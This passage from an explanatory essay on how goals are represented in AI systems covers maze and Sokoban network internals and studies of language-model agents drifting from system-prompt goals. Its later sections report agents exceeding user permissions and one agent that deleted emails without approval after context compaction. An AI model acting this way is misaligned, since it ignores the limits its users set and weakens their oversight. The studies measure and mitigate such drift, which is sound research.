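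Finally, they set one activation out of 32,768, a single number in one grid, to a high value, as if the cheese were at that spot. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This is about as close as anyone has come to giving a new goal to a network that has no separate input for one.

The edit worked only partly. The mouse was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edited spot just as it sometimes ignored the cheese. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability per step of moving straight toward the chosen square. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

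It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal or a belief. The network may still have been heading for the cheese, but with a false belief about where it was. The same behaviour fits both descriptions, which is the difficulty Newell's observer faced. Either way, the edit can only send the mouse to a place. It can't be used to request the longest route or a tour of every dead end.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

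In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each stands on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning in general. Researchers have trained networks to play it well without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure, and have then examined the networks' internal workings.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such network forms internal plans for its boxes and its own movements, in a way that suggests search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. That network has 96 grids that carry information from one moment to the next, and 59 of them hold plans. A high number at a square in a "right" grid means that when a box reaches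 that square, the player will push it right.

The researchers tested this by preventing grids from carrying over information from earlier moments, so that the network had to recalculate them from the current picture. This lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 plan grids and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen plan grids, which lowered it by 41.3%. By editing the grids that hold the boxes' paths, they could make the player take a different move of their choosing in 86.3% of cases.

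The network builds a plan from both ends:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends the marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. At a wall or another obstacle it puts a negative number, which spreads back along the path and erases the last few steps, so that another path can grow.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other.

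The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a transition function that the network learned by itself. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kind of grids and weights in four other separately trained networks.

This is much closer to a planner than to the value table for the house. It also has something like an interchangeable goal, since the targets are part of the picture and anyone can move them. But the rule that boxes belong on targets isn't in the picture. It seems to lie in the weights that start paths at the target squares, so a player who wanted the boxes lined up along the left wall would probably have to retrain the network or edit those weights. Manhattan distance has a similar limit in the 8-puzzle.

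### A goal written as a sentence

A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly sends text to a large language model and carries out the actions in the model's replies. Its goal is usually a sentence in the *system prompt*, the instructions the operator puts at the start of the text. The operator can change the goal by rewriting that sentence, without changing the weights, much as a PDDL user edits the problem file.

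By this test, language-model agents allow free substitution over a far wider range of goals than any symbolic planner, because a goal only has to be expressible in words. But they barely store the goal separately. The sentence stating it is in the same stream of text as the facts, other people's messages and the agent's own earlier actions, much as the wish to be at the airport was stored among the facts in McCarthy's Advice Taker. Everything in the stream can affect what the model does next.

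Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep to a goal stated in the system prompt. Their agents managed a portfolio of shares for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no share served both goals. The agents then received news articles and emails from investors and colleagues that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to change. The drift score compares the fraction of its budget that an agent put into the right shares with and without this pressure. An agent that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

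When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with profits as the goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal. The agents kept to one goal much better than the other, although the operator had entered both in the same way. Adding sentences such as "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in the hardest setting.

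Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models released in 2025. With the stronger wording, every model except GPT-4o mini, an older one they kept for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. They then made the test harder in several ways. In one version, a new model took over from GPT-4o mini after that model had already drifted. In another, the researchers edited the system prompt after 15 rounds, replacing profits with emissions and sending no message about it. They also tried having a user's message contradict the prompt outright. Three of the models did as follows:

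| Model | After taking over from an agent that had drifted | After the prompt's goal changed | When a user contradicted the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the prompt's goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the prompt every time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal | Followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the prompt |

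Editing the prompt is the nearest equivalent to replacing a planner's goal field at run time. Both remove the old goal, but the edited prompt still contains the agent's 15 rounds of buying profitable shares. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued that pattern, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering switched reliably. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the new instruction or had set it aside because of everything that came before.

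In a further test, the prompt told the agent to pursue lower emissions first and then switch to profits at a certain point. Most newer models recognised the switch, but after a long first phase run by GPT-4o mini, they typically put new money into profitable shares and failed to sell the environmental ones they already held. The test leaves out most of what makes real tasks hard, because each round had only two goals and the right shares were fairly obvious. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of the others, most models recovered better after taking over from a drifting agent. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

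### Limits on long tasks

Drift does not depend only on how full the model's memory is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. How full the memory was did not clearly predict when this happened.

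An agent may also achieve its goal while going beyond what its user allowed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this by running each task four times. For most of the models, an agent that overstepped its permission on a task at least once did so in about 83–86% of the runs of that task. Chance would not produce such a regular pattern, so something about these tasks seems to lead the agents past the limit.

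Many limits of this kind are maintenance goals, and they are easy to lose. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the maximum, the agent typically replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent whose user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed until compaction, then deleted emails without approval. It was still working on the inbox, so a user glancing at its progress would have noticed nothing wrong.

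Better summaries may be hard to produce. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four leading models on three sets of long tasks. No method consistently beat the default, in which the agent writes its own summary, not even one that saved the complete earlier text to a file. But the comparison measured task performance, and an agent can score well on a task while breaking a side condition.

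*Lost in Context Compaction* tries a more specific remedy, a component that extracts the user's side conditions from the conversation. The component preserved over 90% of them, and the agents then complied in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases across three kinds of test. In effect, it keeps the user's conditions separate, as a planner's goal field does with the goal, but the model still has to read and act on them.
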